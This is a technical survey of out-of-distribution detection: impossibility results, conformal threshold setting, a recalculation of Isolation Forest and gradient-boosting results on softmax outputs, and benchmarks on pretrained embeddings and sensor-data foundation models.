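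If the family contains every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions, detection is not learnable with any class of classifiers that allows a choice between flagging and accepting. Much of the difficulty comes from overlap between ID and OOD inputs. Suppose the class contains one classifier that makes no mistakes on ID inputs and another that makes none on OOD inputs. With a single ID class, a detector that accepts everything and one that flags everything meet this condition. If the distributions overlap, no single classifier can avoid both kinds of mistake, and the best compromise depends on how common outliers are, which cannot be estimated from the ID data.

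Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when no input could come from both distributions. Their proof assumes that at least one classifier in the class flags each input as out-of-distribution, that there is no limit on how many different inputs a classifier can accept as in-distribution, and that the class has a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for ordinary supervised learning. For fully connected neural networks, detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible feature vectors is finite. Computers store features with finite precision, so the number is finite, but it is so large that this offers little practical reassurance.

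*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to AUC. Without further assumptions, then, ID data cannot guarantee a good ranking, so the problem cannot be solved just by choosing a better threshold.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the impossibility result for distributions that do not overlap. The result holds with no restriction on the classifiers, and even if the amount of ID data needed can vary between pairs of distributions. When half the inputs are OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below 25% for every non-overlapping pair. The paper also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a class of finite VC dimension contains a perfect detector. In the counterexample, each classifier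 accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. If all the outliers fall on the missing number, ID samples do not reveal which number it is.

### Real outliers are not arbitrary

These theorems require a detector to handle even outliers chosen to defeat it, but real outliers are seldom that difficult. Zhang and colleagues argue that datasets such as CIFAR-10 and house numbers probably do not overlap, because nobody would expect to find a house number among images of animals and vehicles, however many they sampled. They acknowledge that this assumption is untestable. If it holds, the true ID density is zero for every outlier and positive for every ID input, so scoring inputs by their true density gives a perfect AUC. A one-class SVM would only need to find the boundary of the region where ID inputs occur.

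On this view, density models fail on house numbers because they estimate the density badly, and even a small error can be enough. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 10,000 possible outliers. A model that wrongly gives 1% of its total probability to the outliers, spread evenly, assigns a probability of 0.000001 to each outlier and 0.00000099 to each ID image. It therefore rates every outlier as more likely than every ID image, and the AUC falls to 0. Yet the average log-likelihood of ID images, the usual measure of such a model's quality, drops only from −13.8155 to −13.8255.

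Detection becomes possible if there is a known gap between the two distributions. Suppose every outlier lies more than a distance τ from every possible ID input. Garov and Chaudhuri draw a ball of radius τ around each ID training point and flag everything outside the balls, which is a nearest-neighbour detector with threshold τ. No outlier can fall inside a ball, so the miss rate is zero. As training points accumulate, the balls cover more of the ID distribution and the false alarm rate falls towards zero.

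They also proved that detection is learnable without a gap if the distributions do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. For example, if a smooth OOD density is zero at an ID point, it can rise only gradually around that point, so outliers must be rare nearby.

Both guarantees require the developer to know something that ID data do not provide, either τ or a limit on how fast the density can change. They may also require an impractical amount of ID data. Dividing a cube into smaller cubes half as wide produces about a thousand cubes with 10 features and about a million with 20, so if the data are spread throughout the space, covering it would take an enormous sample. Network features often occupy a much smaller part of their space, which makes the problem easier to a degree that depends on the network.

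Realistic outliers can still include difficult cases. Yoon and colleagues searched for changes to the house-number images that made each detector most confident they were ID. The worst changes to brightness, contrast and colour reduced a Mahalanobis detector's AUC from 0.993 to 0.484. The AUC of CSI, which combines several scores in self-supervised features, fell only from 0.998 to 0.992. The changed images are still recognisable house numbers, but the search was adversarial, so the results do not show how often such images occur.

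### What the features leave out

The feature vectors of ID and OOD images might overlap even if the images themselves never do. This possibility is central to the critique by Li and colleagues, who argue that feature-based methods measure whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, when the developer wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution.

A network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks was then given dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and a Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 0.537.

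To measure how much information the features of larger networks contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier with access to both ID and OOD features, and tested it on new examples. On a difficult set of ImageNet outliers, its AUC stayed more than 5 points below perfect even for a very large network trained on internet-scale data. A nonlinear classifier might do better, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, any linear score has an AUC of 0.5, while the density ratio reaches 0.94.

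They also found that irrelevant information in the features can hurt detection, even when the features contain the right information too. When they used OOD data to choose a few directions in feature space and computed the Mahalanobis score from those alone, its AUC rose by more than 10 points on average. A detector fitted only to ID data has no way to make this choice. Choosing directions for the wrong outliers may also make detection worse, as happened for one network, where directions that helped with one set of outliers hurt on two others.

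The results on separated distributions partly answer the critique. If outliers lie far from ID inputs in feature space, measuring distance gives the right answer even though it addresses a different question. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes perform reasonably well on benchmarks. Their argument rules out a general guarantee, so how well a detector works in a particular case must be determined by experiment.

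Supervision does not remove the problem either. Li and colleagues found that adding a class for outliers, which they describe as the most natural fix, worked only when the training outliers resembled the test outliers. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines.

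### Setting the false alarm rate from ID inputs

One guarantee does hold without any assumption about outliers. The developer scores a calibration set of n held-out ID inputs and compares each new input with them:

conformal p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score)/(n + 1).

A small p-value means that few calibration inputs look as unusual as the new one. For a target false alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags an input if its p-value is 0.05 or less. With 99 calibration inputs, it flags any input that scores above the fifth-highest calibration score.

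If the new input is ID, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is in the top five is 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. This holds for any detector and any number of features. At least 19 calibration inputs are necessary, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value is above 0.05.

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has only one. The realised false alarm rate for a given set depends on where its fifth-highest score happens to fall. When α(n + 1) is a whole number and there are no ties, this rate has a mean of α and a standard deviation of

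√(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)),

where α is the target.

| Calibration inputs | Average false alarm rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5% | 2.2 points |
| 1,999 | 5% | 0.5 points |

With 99 calibration inputs, there is about a 9% chance that the realised rate is above 8%. With 1,999, the chance is negligible.

The guarantee assumes that calibration inputs and future ID inputs are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, but a new camera or a change in what customers ask about may break the assumption. If ID scores are normally distributed and later shift upwards by one standard deviation, a threshold that used to flag 5% of ID inputs will flag 26%.

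The false alarm guarantee holds even for a useless detector. A detector that scores inputs at random would flag 5% of ID inputs and 5% of OOD inputs, so it would miss 95% of OOD inputs. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, calibration gives both the low-density score and the density ratio a 5% false alarm rate, but the low-density score misses practically every outlier, while the density ratio misses 53%.

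ID data alone cannot determine a detector's miss rate. For any detector that accepts some inputs and flags others, the miss rate is 100% if all outliers fall among the inputs it accepts and zero if they all fall among those it flags. The ID data are identical in both cases. A developer can set the false alarm rate without outliers but needs outliers, or an assumption about them, to know the miss rate. Later experiments address how many labelled outliers this takes.

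### What unlabelled inputs add

A system in use often collects plenty of unlabelled inputs, some ID and some OOD. If a fraction π of them are OOD and the rest follow the original ID distribution, their density is

m(x) = (1 − π)p(x) + πq(x).

Dividing the mixture density by p(x) gives 1 − π + πr(x), which rises with r(x). So with enough data, a classifier trained to separate known ID inputs from the unlabelled mixture learns to rank inputs in the same order as the density ratio, without any labelled outliers. The developer doesn't need to know π, although rare outliers make the ranking harder to learn from a limited sample.

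The miss rate is still uncertain because it depends on π. Suppose a detector flags 5% of ID inputs and 14% of the mixture. If 10% of the mixture is OOD, ID inputs account for 4.5 of those 14 percentage points and OOD inputs for the other 9.5, so the miss rate is 5%. If 20% is OOD, ID inputs account for 4 points and OOD inputs for 10, so the miss rate is 50%.

The mixture does put a lower limit on π. In this example, at least 9.5% of the inputs must be OOD, because the detector could not otherwise have flagged so many. With unlimited data, the developer could find π exactly if some region of feature space contained ID inputs but no outliers, because m(x)/p(x) would reach its minimum there, at 1 − π. This again requires an assumption about the outliers, but a much weaker one than specifying where they all lie.

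## A direct comparison of Isolation Forest and a supervised classifier on softmax outputs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021, revised 2022) was an early test of both kinds of detector on the same feature vectors. Diers and Pigorsch fitted an Isolation Forest to the softmax outputs of image classifiers and compared it with a supervised detector trained on the same outputs plus those of some outliers. On average, the supervised detector made about half as many mistakes. Some of the forest's mistakes came from a poor ranking and others from the software's default threshold, and the published figures are detailed enough to distinguish the two causes.

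### How the experiment worked

Diers and Pigorsch used five ID datasets, each with its own network: photographs of cats and dogs, cassava leaves sorted by disease, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) and Cars196 (photographs of 196 car models). They tested each network's detectors on outliers from the other four datasets, Textures (photographs of surfaces) and SVHN (house numbers), for a total of thirty pairings. The feature vectors range from two numbers for cats and dogs to 196 for cars.

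The forest learned only from the outputs for ID validation images, which the network had not trained on. The supervised detector, a gradient boosting classifier, learned from the same outputs and from those for Food101, a set of food photographs used as auxiliary outliers. Food101 was not one of the six test sets, so the classifier had to generalize from food photographs to other outliers.

Gradient boosting sums the outputs of many small decision trees, fitting each tree to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. By default, scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.GradientBoostingClassifier* uses 100 trees, each at most three splits deep, and multiplies each tree's contribution by 0.1. The classifier converts the sum into a probability that the input is OOD and flags the input if that probability is above 0.5. Diers and Pigorsch kept the defaults for both detectors, so the Isolation Forest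 also flagged inputs with scores above 0.5.

They also tested three methods designed for OOD detection:

- Maximum softmax, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, flags an input if its highest class probability is low.
- ODIN slightly alters the input and rescales the logits before taking the highest probability.
- Outlier Exposure fine-tunes the network on outliers so that it spreads its probability evenly over the classes when it meets one.

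For these three detectors, Diers and Pigorsch set the threshold so that 5% of ID inputs are flagged. The error figures therefore compare detectors whose thresholds were set in different ways.

### The averages

| Detector | AUC | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
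| ODIN | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Diers and Pigorsch describe the forest's results as comparable to those of the specialised methods. That is fair for the averages, but the forest's AUC is no better than that of maximum softmax, which needs no second model. ODIN's low AUC is surprising, since *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reported a significant improvement over maximum softmax. These networks or settings may not have suited ODIN.

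The AUCs for the separate ID datasets are much less even:

| ID dataset | Classes | Maximum softmax | Isolation Forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cassava | 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Cars196 | 196 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Nearly all of boosting's average advantage over Isolation Forest comes from the two datasets with many classes. On the other three, Isolation Forest ranks inputs about as well as boosting, even though its training data contained no outliers.

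The Cars196 row also shows that the softmax outputs contained enough information to separate cars from other images almost perfectly. The forest and maximum softmax used the same outputs as boosting but captured less of that information.

### Why many classes are hard for the forest

A simplified case suggests what went wrong. Diers and Pigorsch trained their networks with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class below 1 and raises the others above 0. With their setting of 0.2 and 100 classes, the target is 0.802 for the correct class and 0.002 for each of the others. Suppose that every ID output matches these targets exactly.

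Each tree uses a sample of 256 outputs, with only two or three from each class. A cut on one class's feature falls between 0.002 and 0.802 and separates those two or three points from the rest. After eight such cuts, about 235 of the 256 points are still together. An input in this group has a path length of 8 plus an adjustment of about 10 for the unsplit points, which gives a score of about 0.29. A few trees will isolate the input sooner, but its average score stays far below 0.5.

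The forest's ranking is also worse. It gives nearly the same score to an output of 0.802 for one class and an undecided output of 0.402 for each of two classes. A cut separates the first output from the main group whenever it uses that one class, and separates the second half the time when it uses either of the two classes, so both have a 1 in 100 chance of being separated at the first cut. Maximum softmax would easily distinguish them, with scores of 0.802 and 0.402.

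With ten classes, about 26 of the 256 points belong to each class, so later cuts within a class can still isolate an unusual output. Real outputs vary more than these, which may be why the forest's AUC on CIFAR-100 is 0.71 rather than 0.5.

### Cars and house numbers

The forest's results for Cars196 against SVHN look contradictory. Its AUC is 0.92, yet its detection error is 0.5543, worse than a coin toss. The test set holds 8,041 photographs of cars and 10,000 of house numbers. A detector that accepts every input gets all the cars right and all the house numbers wrong, so its error is

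10,000/(10,000 + 8,041) = 0.5543.

The forest's published error equals the outliers' share of the test set to four decimal places, so the forest evidently flagged nothing at its default threshold. The same happened with the other five kinds of outlier for Cars196 and with all six for CIFAR-100.

On cats and dogs, the same default threshold of 0.5 flagged too many ID images. The forest made about 910 mistakes whether the outliers were 1,885 cassava leaves, 8,041 cars or 10,000 house numbers. Since the count hardly changed with the outliers, the mistakes must be mostly false alarms, and 910 is about 20% of the 4,652 ID images. The false alarm rate at this threshold was therefore about 20% for this network, compared with zero for two others.

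Diers and Pigorsch do not report the forest's error at a better threshold, but it can be calculated from their other figures. At 5% false alarms, the forest misses 38.82% of the house numbers. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of the ID scores, its error would be

(0.05 × 8,041 + 0.3882 × 10,000)/18,041 = 0.237,

or about 24%. This is a recalculation, not a published result, and it assumes that the paper defines the miss rate in the same way for every detector.

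Maximum softmax provides a check, because Diers and Pigorsch did set its threshold at this percentile. Its miss rate on the same pairing is 0.9612, and the formula gives

(0.05 × 8,041 + 0.9612 × 10,000)/18,041 = 0.5551,

which is exactly the published error. The formula also reproduces the other 29 published errors for maximum softmax to within 0.001. (The paper describes its "OOD error" as the number of misclassified OOD images, but these calculations show that it counts false alarms as well.)

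Moving the threshold would therefore remove 32 percentage points of the forest's error without changing the forest or using any labelled outliers. The remaining 24% is ten times the error of gradient boosting, which was 2.4% on this pairing with an AUC of 0.997, and this remaining gap comes mainly from the forest's ranking of the inputs.

### When the ranking is the problem

With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and the same house numbers as outliers, the forest's error is 0.50. There are 10,000 images of each kind, so this too is the error of a detector that accepts everything. But here the AUC is only 0.70, and the forest misses 97.25% of the house numbers at 5% false alarms. A threshold at the 95th percentile would give

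(0.05 × 10,000 + 0.9725 × 10,000)/20,000 = 0.511,

slightly worse than flagging nothing. The new threshold catches 275 house numbers at the cost of 500 false alarms.

A different threshold may give fewer errors. With an AUC of 0.70, the error rate on an even mix of inliers and outliers could be as low as about 15%. But the developer would need outliers to find that threshold, and the forest would still rank many house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-100 images.

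Supervision with food images did not solve this either. Gradient boosting had an AUC of 0.72 and an error of 0.47, and maximum softmax had an AUC of 0.71. Only Outlier Exposure, which changes the network itself, did clearly better, at 0.81. Perhaps this network's outputs for house numbers overlapped with those for ordinary images, or food images were the wrong training data for detecting house numbers. A classifier trained on house numbers could have helped tell these explanations apart, but Diers and Pigorsch did not train one.

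### The same threshold rule for every detector

The same formula can be used to recalculate the results for Isolation Forest and gradient boosting under the threshold rule that the other three methods used. The recalculated columns in the table below show the average over the six kinds of outlier for each ID dataset, with every threshold set to give a 5% false-alarm rate.

| ID dataset | Forest, published error | Forest, recalculated | Boosting, published error | Boosting, recalculated |
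|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Cars196 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cassava | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Boosting still outperforms the forest, so its advantage does not depend on the forest's bad default. The forest's small advantage over maximum softmax (0.26 against 0.30) disappears.

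The percentile threshold reduces the forest's error on three datasets, barely changes it on CIFAR-100 and nearly triples it on Cassava. The Cassava increase is due in large part to the make-up of the test set. There are only 1,885 leaf images, so when the outliers are the 10,000 images of CIFAR-10, 84% of the inputs are OOD and misses affect the error far more than false alarms do. At 5% false alarms, the forest misses 60% of the CIFAR-10 images, for an error of 52%. Its published error was 9%, because the default threshold flagged more leaves and missed far fewer outliers.

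That doesn't make the default a good choice. When the outliers were cats and dogs, cars or textures, the forest's published error on Cassava was higher than that of a detector that flags everything. For cars, it was 30%, compared with 19% for flagging everything. The default's extra false alarms would do much more harm where outliers are rare.

### What the food images taught the classifier

Gradient boosting distinguished house numbers from cars without training on any house numbers. To see why this might work, Diers and Pigorsch applied t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to the outputs of the CIFAR-10 network. The ID images formed a cluster for each class, and the images of food and house numbers fell between the clusters. A classifier that learns to flag that space using food will also flag house numbers. They caution that t-SNE does not preserve the overall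 layout of the data, so the plot is suggestive at best.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and Cars196 as the outliers, however, boosting had an AUC of only 0.74, while the forest reached 0.94. CIFAR-10 has a class for automobiles, so a network trained on it may have been confident about many of the cars. If boosting had learned from food that outliers produce low-confidence outputs, it would have missed those cars. Maximum softmax, which relies only on low confidence to detect outliers, also had a poor AUC of 0.70. The forest had learned no such rule from food and may have detected something else unusual in the outputs. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, also found that a forest outperformed supervised detectors on unfamiliar kinds of outlier.

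Boosting's threshold also failed on the cars. Its error was 44.8%, slightly above the 44.6% from accepting every input, and a threshold set at the ID percentile would have reduced it to 25%. A threshold learned from labelled outliers suits those outliers but may not suit others.

A network trained on CIFAR-10 is right to label a photograph of a car "automobile", so pairing CIFAR-10 with car photographs tests for covariate shift more than for unknown classes. The same is true of the cats and dogs, since CIFAR-10 has classes for both. These pairings count towards the averages like any other.

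### What Diers and Pigorsch did not test

All the detectors except Outlier Exposure worked with the outputs of an unmodified network, and none used its hidden layers. The softmax function preserves only the differences between logits, so logits of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 11. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports that this loss of information can destroy structure useful for OOD detection. Earlier layers may retain more information, so the forest's weak results on CIFAR-100 might not apply to features from those layers.

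Diers and Pigorsch suggest that a detector gains from using the whole output instead of only its highest value. Later work on logits supports this. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, combined the highest logit with several others and reduced the miss rate at 5% false alarms by 6.73% on ImageNet, compared with using the highest logit alone. But on CIFAR-100, the Isolation Forest used all the outputs and still did worse than a detector that used only the largest.

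Label smoothing may have lowered the scores in general. In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) trained networks on three datasets and found that smoothing always worsened OOD detection, and that more smoothing worsened it further. Smoothing moves the outputs for ID images towards a uniform distribution over the classes, which Outlier Exposure trains a network to produce for outliers. Lee and Cheon did not test an Isolation Forest, so it is unclear whether smoothing lowered the forest's scores more or less than those of the other detectors.

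The experiment did not include a one-class SVM, which might behave quite differently on the same outputs. In the simplified 100-class case, the undecided output lies about 0.57 from the nearest ID outputs, while ID outputs of the same class coincide. A one-class SVM with a narrow enough kernel would be sensitive to that distance, although the forest hardly is. Diers and Pigorsch also did not tune the forest, for example by drawing more than 256 points per tree, which would have given each tree more examples of each class.

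The comparison used a single set of auxiliary outliers for the supervised classifier and never varied how many food images the classifier received. It therefore doesn't show how many labelled outliers a developer would need to match gradient boosting's error of 0.14.

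## Benchmarks on hidden-layer features and pretrained embeddings

Diers and Pigorsch gave their detectors only the softmax output. Other researchers have used hidden-layer features or pretrained embeddings, which are feature vectors from a network already trained on other data. Published AUCs for detectors fitted to such features range from above 0.99 to below 0.5, and the choice of features and outliers often matters more than the choice of detector.

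### A one-class SVM on an early layer

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) applied the one-class SVM to an earlier layer than the usual penultimate one. Training pushes the penultimate layer to separate the classes, so ID inputs form one cluster per class and outliers can fall between the clusters. They argued that in some earlier layer all the ID inputs would form a single region, which is easier to enclose.

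Their detector averages the absolute values in each grid of a convolutional layer. The SVM has a Gaussian kernel and ν = 0.001, so at most 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can lie outside the boundary. They fitted a separate SVM to each layer and kept the layer with the lowest detection error on ID test images and one OOD dataset.

The table shows some of their AUCs for two common network designs, VGG-16 and a 44-layer ResNet. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

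| Network and ID data | Outliers | Maximum softmax | ODIN | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

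The SVM has the highest AUC in every row, and its lead is largest with 100 classes, where the Isolation Forest did very badly on softmax outputs. Abdelzad and colleagues also tested a Mahalanobis detector, but they ran it on the logits layer, so its lower AUCs do not show which detector is better on the same features.

Some of these outliers may have been too easy to detect. *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2021) notes that widely used shrunken versions of LSUN and ImageNet contain artificial noise from faulty resizing. On a corrected version of LSUN, the AUC of CSI, the self-supervised detector mentioned earlier, falls from 0.975 to 0.903. An early layer responds to edges and textures, so it could pick up such noise regardless of what the picture shows. If Abdelzad and colleagues used the faulty versions, their LSUN figures are probably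 too high. The house-number images are not among the faulty sets, but they look so unlike CIFAR-10 that texture alone may be enough to distinguish them. Abdelzad and colleagues did not test a new class photographed in the same style as the ID images, which would be harder for an early layer to detect.

Later results on intermediate layers are mixed. Mahjabin's master's thesis, *Anomaly Detection with Pre-trained CNN Features* (2026), compared several depths of a ResNet-50 and found intermediate layers the most reliable on complex photographs. *Mysteries of the Deep*, as noted earlier, found little benefit from using them.

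### Features learned without class labels

A classifier's features reflect the classes it was trained to separate. Self-supervised training avoids this by using no class labels. Contrastive self-supervised training uses two altered copies of each image, such as two different crops, and trains the network to produce similar features for the two copies and different features for different images.

In 2021, Sohn and colleagues trained such a network on the ID images alone and then fitted a one-class SVM or a kernel density estimate to its features. Xiao and colleagues point out two complications: training can take more than a thousand passes through the data, and the method treats some strongly altered copies as different images, which stand in for outliers. The method needs no real outliers, but the developer has to guess which alterations resemble them.

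Xiao and colleagues asked whether a developer could skip this training. They took a ResNet-50 that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, by contrastive training, and left it unchanged. They then grouped the ID feature vectors into clusters and scored each new image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. These are the AUCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data:

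| Features | House numbers | LSUN, corrected | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI, trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.892 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised | 0.983 | 0.929 | 0.817 |
| ImageNet, trained as a classifier | 0.863 | 0.699 | 0.704 |

The pretrained self-supervised features do about as well as CSI when the outliers come from a visibly different dataset. They score 7.5 points lower than CSI on CIFAR-100, whose images look like those of CIFAR-10 but show other objects. CIFAR-100 is the test closest to detecting an unknown class, so the paper's suggestion that learning from ID data may be unnecessary holds only for the easier outliers.

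Both ImageNet rows use the same network design, but the self-supervised features score 11 to 23 points higher. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a classifier retains mainly the information needed to predict ImageNet's labels, while contrastive training captures more of an image's content. Either network may also have been trained on images of many of the objects later used as outliers, which a developer cannot count on in practice.

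### Several detectors on the same embeddings

Fitting simple detectors to pretrained embeddings has become a standard benchmark. *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tests twelve detectors on 148 tasks. The image embeddings came from a ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT), both trained on ImageNet, and the text embeddings came from the language models BERT and RoBERTa. In a typical task, one class is normal and 5% of the inputs come from other classes.

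Their own detector, which measures how much the diversity of the dataset changes when an input is removed, ranked first. The averages below cover three of the simpler detectors and weight each combination of dataset and network equally.

| Detector | Mean AUC, images | Mean AUC, text |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Mahalanobis, several clusters | 0.79 | 0.62 |

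The Mahalanobis score beat Isolation Forest in all 20 combinations, and the nearest-neighbour score beat it in 17. This fits the forest's known weakness on unusual combinations of features. The comparison is slightly uneven because the forest used raw embeddings, while the other two used embeddings rescaled to length 1.

Changing the network had a larger effect than changing the detector. With CIFAR-10 images, Isolation Forest's AUC rose from 0.63 on ResNet18 embeddings to 0.88 on ViT embeddings. But the same change lowered the AUC from 0.58 to 0.53 when one house-number digit was normal and the other digits were outliers. On film reviews, with positive reviews as normal and negative ones as outliers, the forest scored 0.49 with either language model, and none of the twelve detectors exceeded 0.54. The embeddings may well contain the reviewer's opinion, but nothing in these detectors' training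 indicates that opinion matters more than the plot or the writing style.

Pasarkar and Dieng fitted each detector to the same unlabelled mixture of inliers and outliers that it then scored. Fitting to this mixture instead of to ID data alone could make outliers easier or harder to detect. A forest isolates an extreme outlier more easily when that outlier is in the training data, as the six-value example showed. But a group of similar outliers in the training data can look normal to a nearest-neighbour detector because they are close to each other.

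Mahjabin's thesis compares a one-class SVM with an Isolation Forest, both fitted to the same features from in-distribution data only. For each test, Mahjabin picked two similar classes, trained a small network on all the other classes, and took 128 features from its last pooling layer. Mahjabin then fitted the detectors to one of the two classes and treated the other as outliers. Over thirteen pairs, the mean AUC was 0.86 for the SVM and 0.84 for the forest, and the SVM did better on nine.

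Local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours, averaged 0.87. These gaps are much smaller than the differences between pairs. With the digit 0 as normal and 1 as the outlier, both main detectors had an AUC above 0.99. With sandals as normal and sneakers as outliers, the SVM had 0.58, the forest 0.49 and local outlier factor 0.72. Thirteen pairs in a master's thesis are weak evidence for preferring the SVM to the forest, but they suggest that neither has a large general advantage.

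The thesis also ran the detectors on raw pixels. On CIFAR-100, network features raised the forest's mean AUC from 0.75 to 0.88 and the SVM's from 0.73 to 0.88. But with dresses as normal and coats as outliers, the forest's AUC fell from 0.94 on pixels to 0.86 on features, perhaps because the network had discarded differences in outline that it did not need for separating its training classes.

### Sensor readings and foundation models

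Two studies from 2026 took features from large pretrained models and used them to find faults in industrial sensor data. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, gave the readings to language models that had learned only from text or code. They stretched the readings from each time step to the length of one of the model's input vectors and passed a window of several steps through the model. They then compressed the output with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and fitted an Isolation Forest. These are the AUCs for each model's best window length:

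| Language model | Servers | Pump | Water treatment | Water distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2 (0.5B) | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Phi-3 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

These results are weak, though on average better than those from a forest fitted directly to the sensor readings. On the water-distribution data, the forest ranked faults as slightly more normal than ordinary operation with every model's features.

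Hermary and colleagues then replaced the trained weights with random numbers. Averaged over all datasets and window lengths, the AUC was 0.60 for each of the four random models, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 for the trained ones. Any benefit to the forest therefore came mostly from the models' structure and hardly at all from their training. With the readings prepared this way, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 also beat the 7-billion-parameter version by 7 to 8 points.

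In *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026) took features from TimesFM, a forecasting model trained on time series, using data from the same water-treatment plant. They ran each of the plant's 51 channels through the model, joined the outputs of all its layers into one vector, and fitted an Isolation Forest to data from normal operation only.

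The results are reported as F1, not AUC. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are real and the share of faulty time steps that the detector flags. The forest scored 0.48, compared with 0.22 for random guessing. In another study, which did not use these embeddings, a nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.78 and an error measure based on principal components scored 0.83. Those scores show that the plant's faults are detectable, but not whether a different detector would have done better on TimesFM's features. The forest was at a disadvantage because, with default settings, it would ignore most of such a long vector.

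Uray and colleagues blame the forecasting model. When they used it to predict the next readings, its error jumped at the start and end of a fault but dropped almost to zero in between, because the model quickly adapted to the faulty pattern. They argue that this adaptability also makes the features of faulty and normal periods overlap. Results from Hermary and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since features from Chronos, another forecasting model, gave Isolation Forest lower AUCs than features from the language models. However, Uray and colleagues note that ChronosAD reports strong results with Chronos features across many datasets, and they could not tell whether the model, the data or the detector explains the difference.

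### The same detectors on 56 networks

Each of these studies uses only a few networks, so it is hard to know how far their rankings of detectors generalise. To test this, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on each of 56 networks. All the networks were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, but with different recipes, such as blending training images together or training on images altered to fool the network. The eight sets of outliers ranged from objects similar to those in ImageNet to handwritten digits.

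The type of outlier accounted for 34% of the variation in AUC. Another 21% came from the pairing of network and detector, meaning that a detector could do well on one network and poorly on another in ways their separate averages would not predict. Several detectors did best on the plain original network, where researchers usually develop and test them.

More accurate classifiers did not reliably make OOD detection easier. Average AUC rose with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the original network's accuracy, and then declined slightly. Training methods that blend images raise accuracy but bring the features closer together, so ID inputs and outliers overlap more.

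Nearest-neighbour scores were among the more stable, with an average AUC of 0.88. Their AUC was 0.89 against ID images that the classifier got right and 0.84 against those it got wrong, while the AUC of maximum softmax fell from 0.91 to 0.68. GRAM, which uses layers throughout the network, had the second-best average rank of the 21 detectors, so intermediate layers can be useful even if no single one is best.

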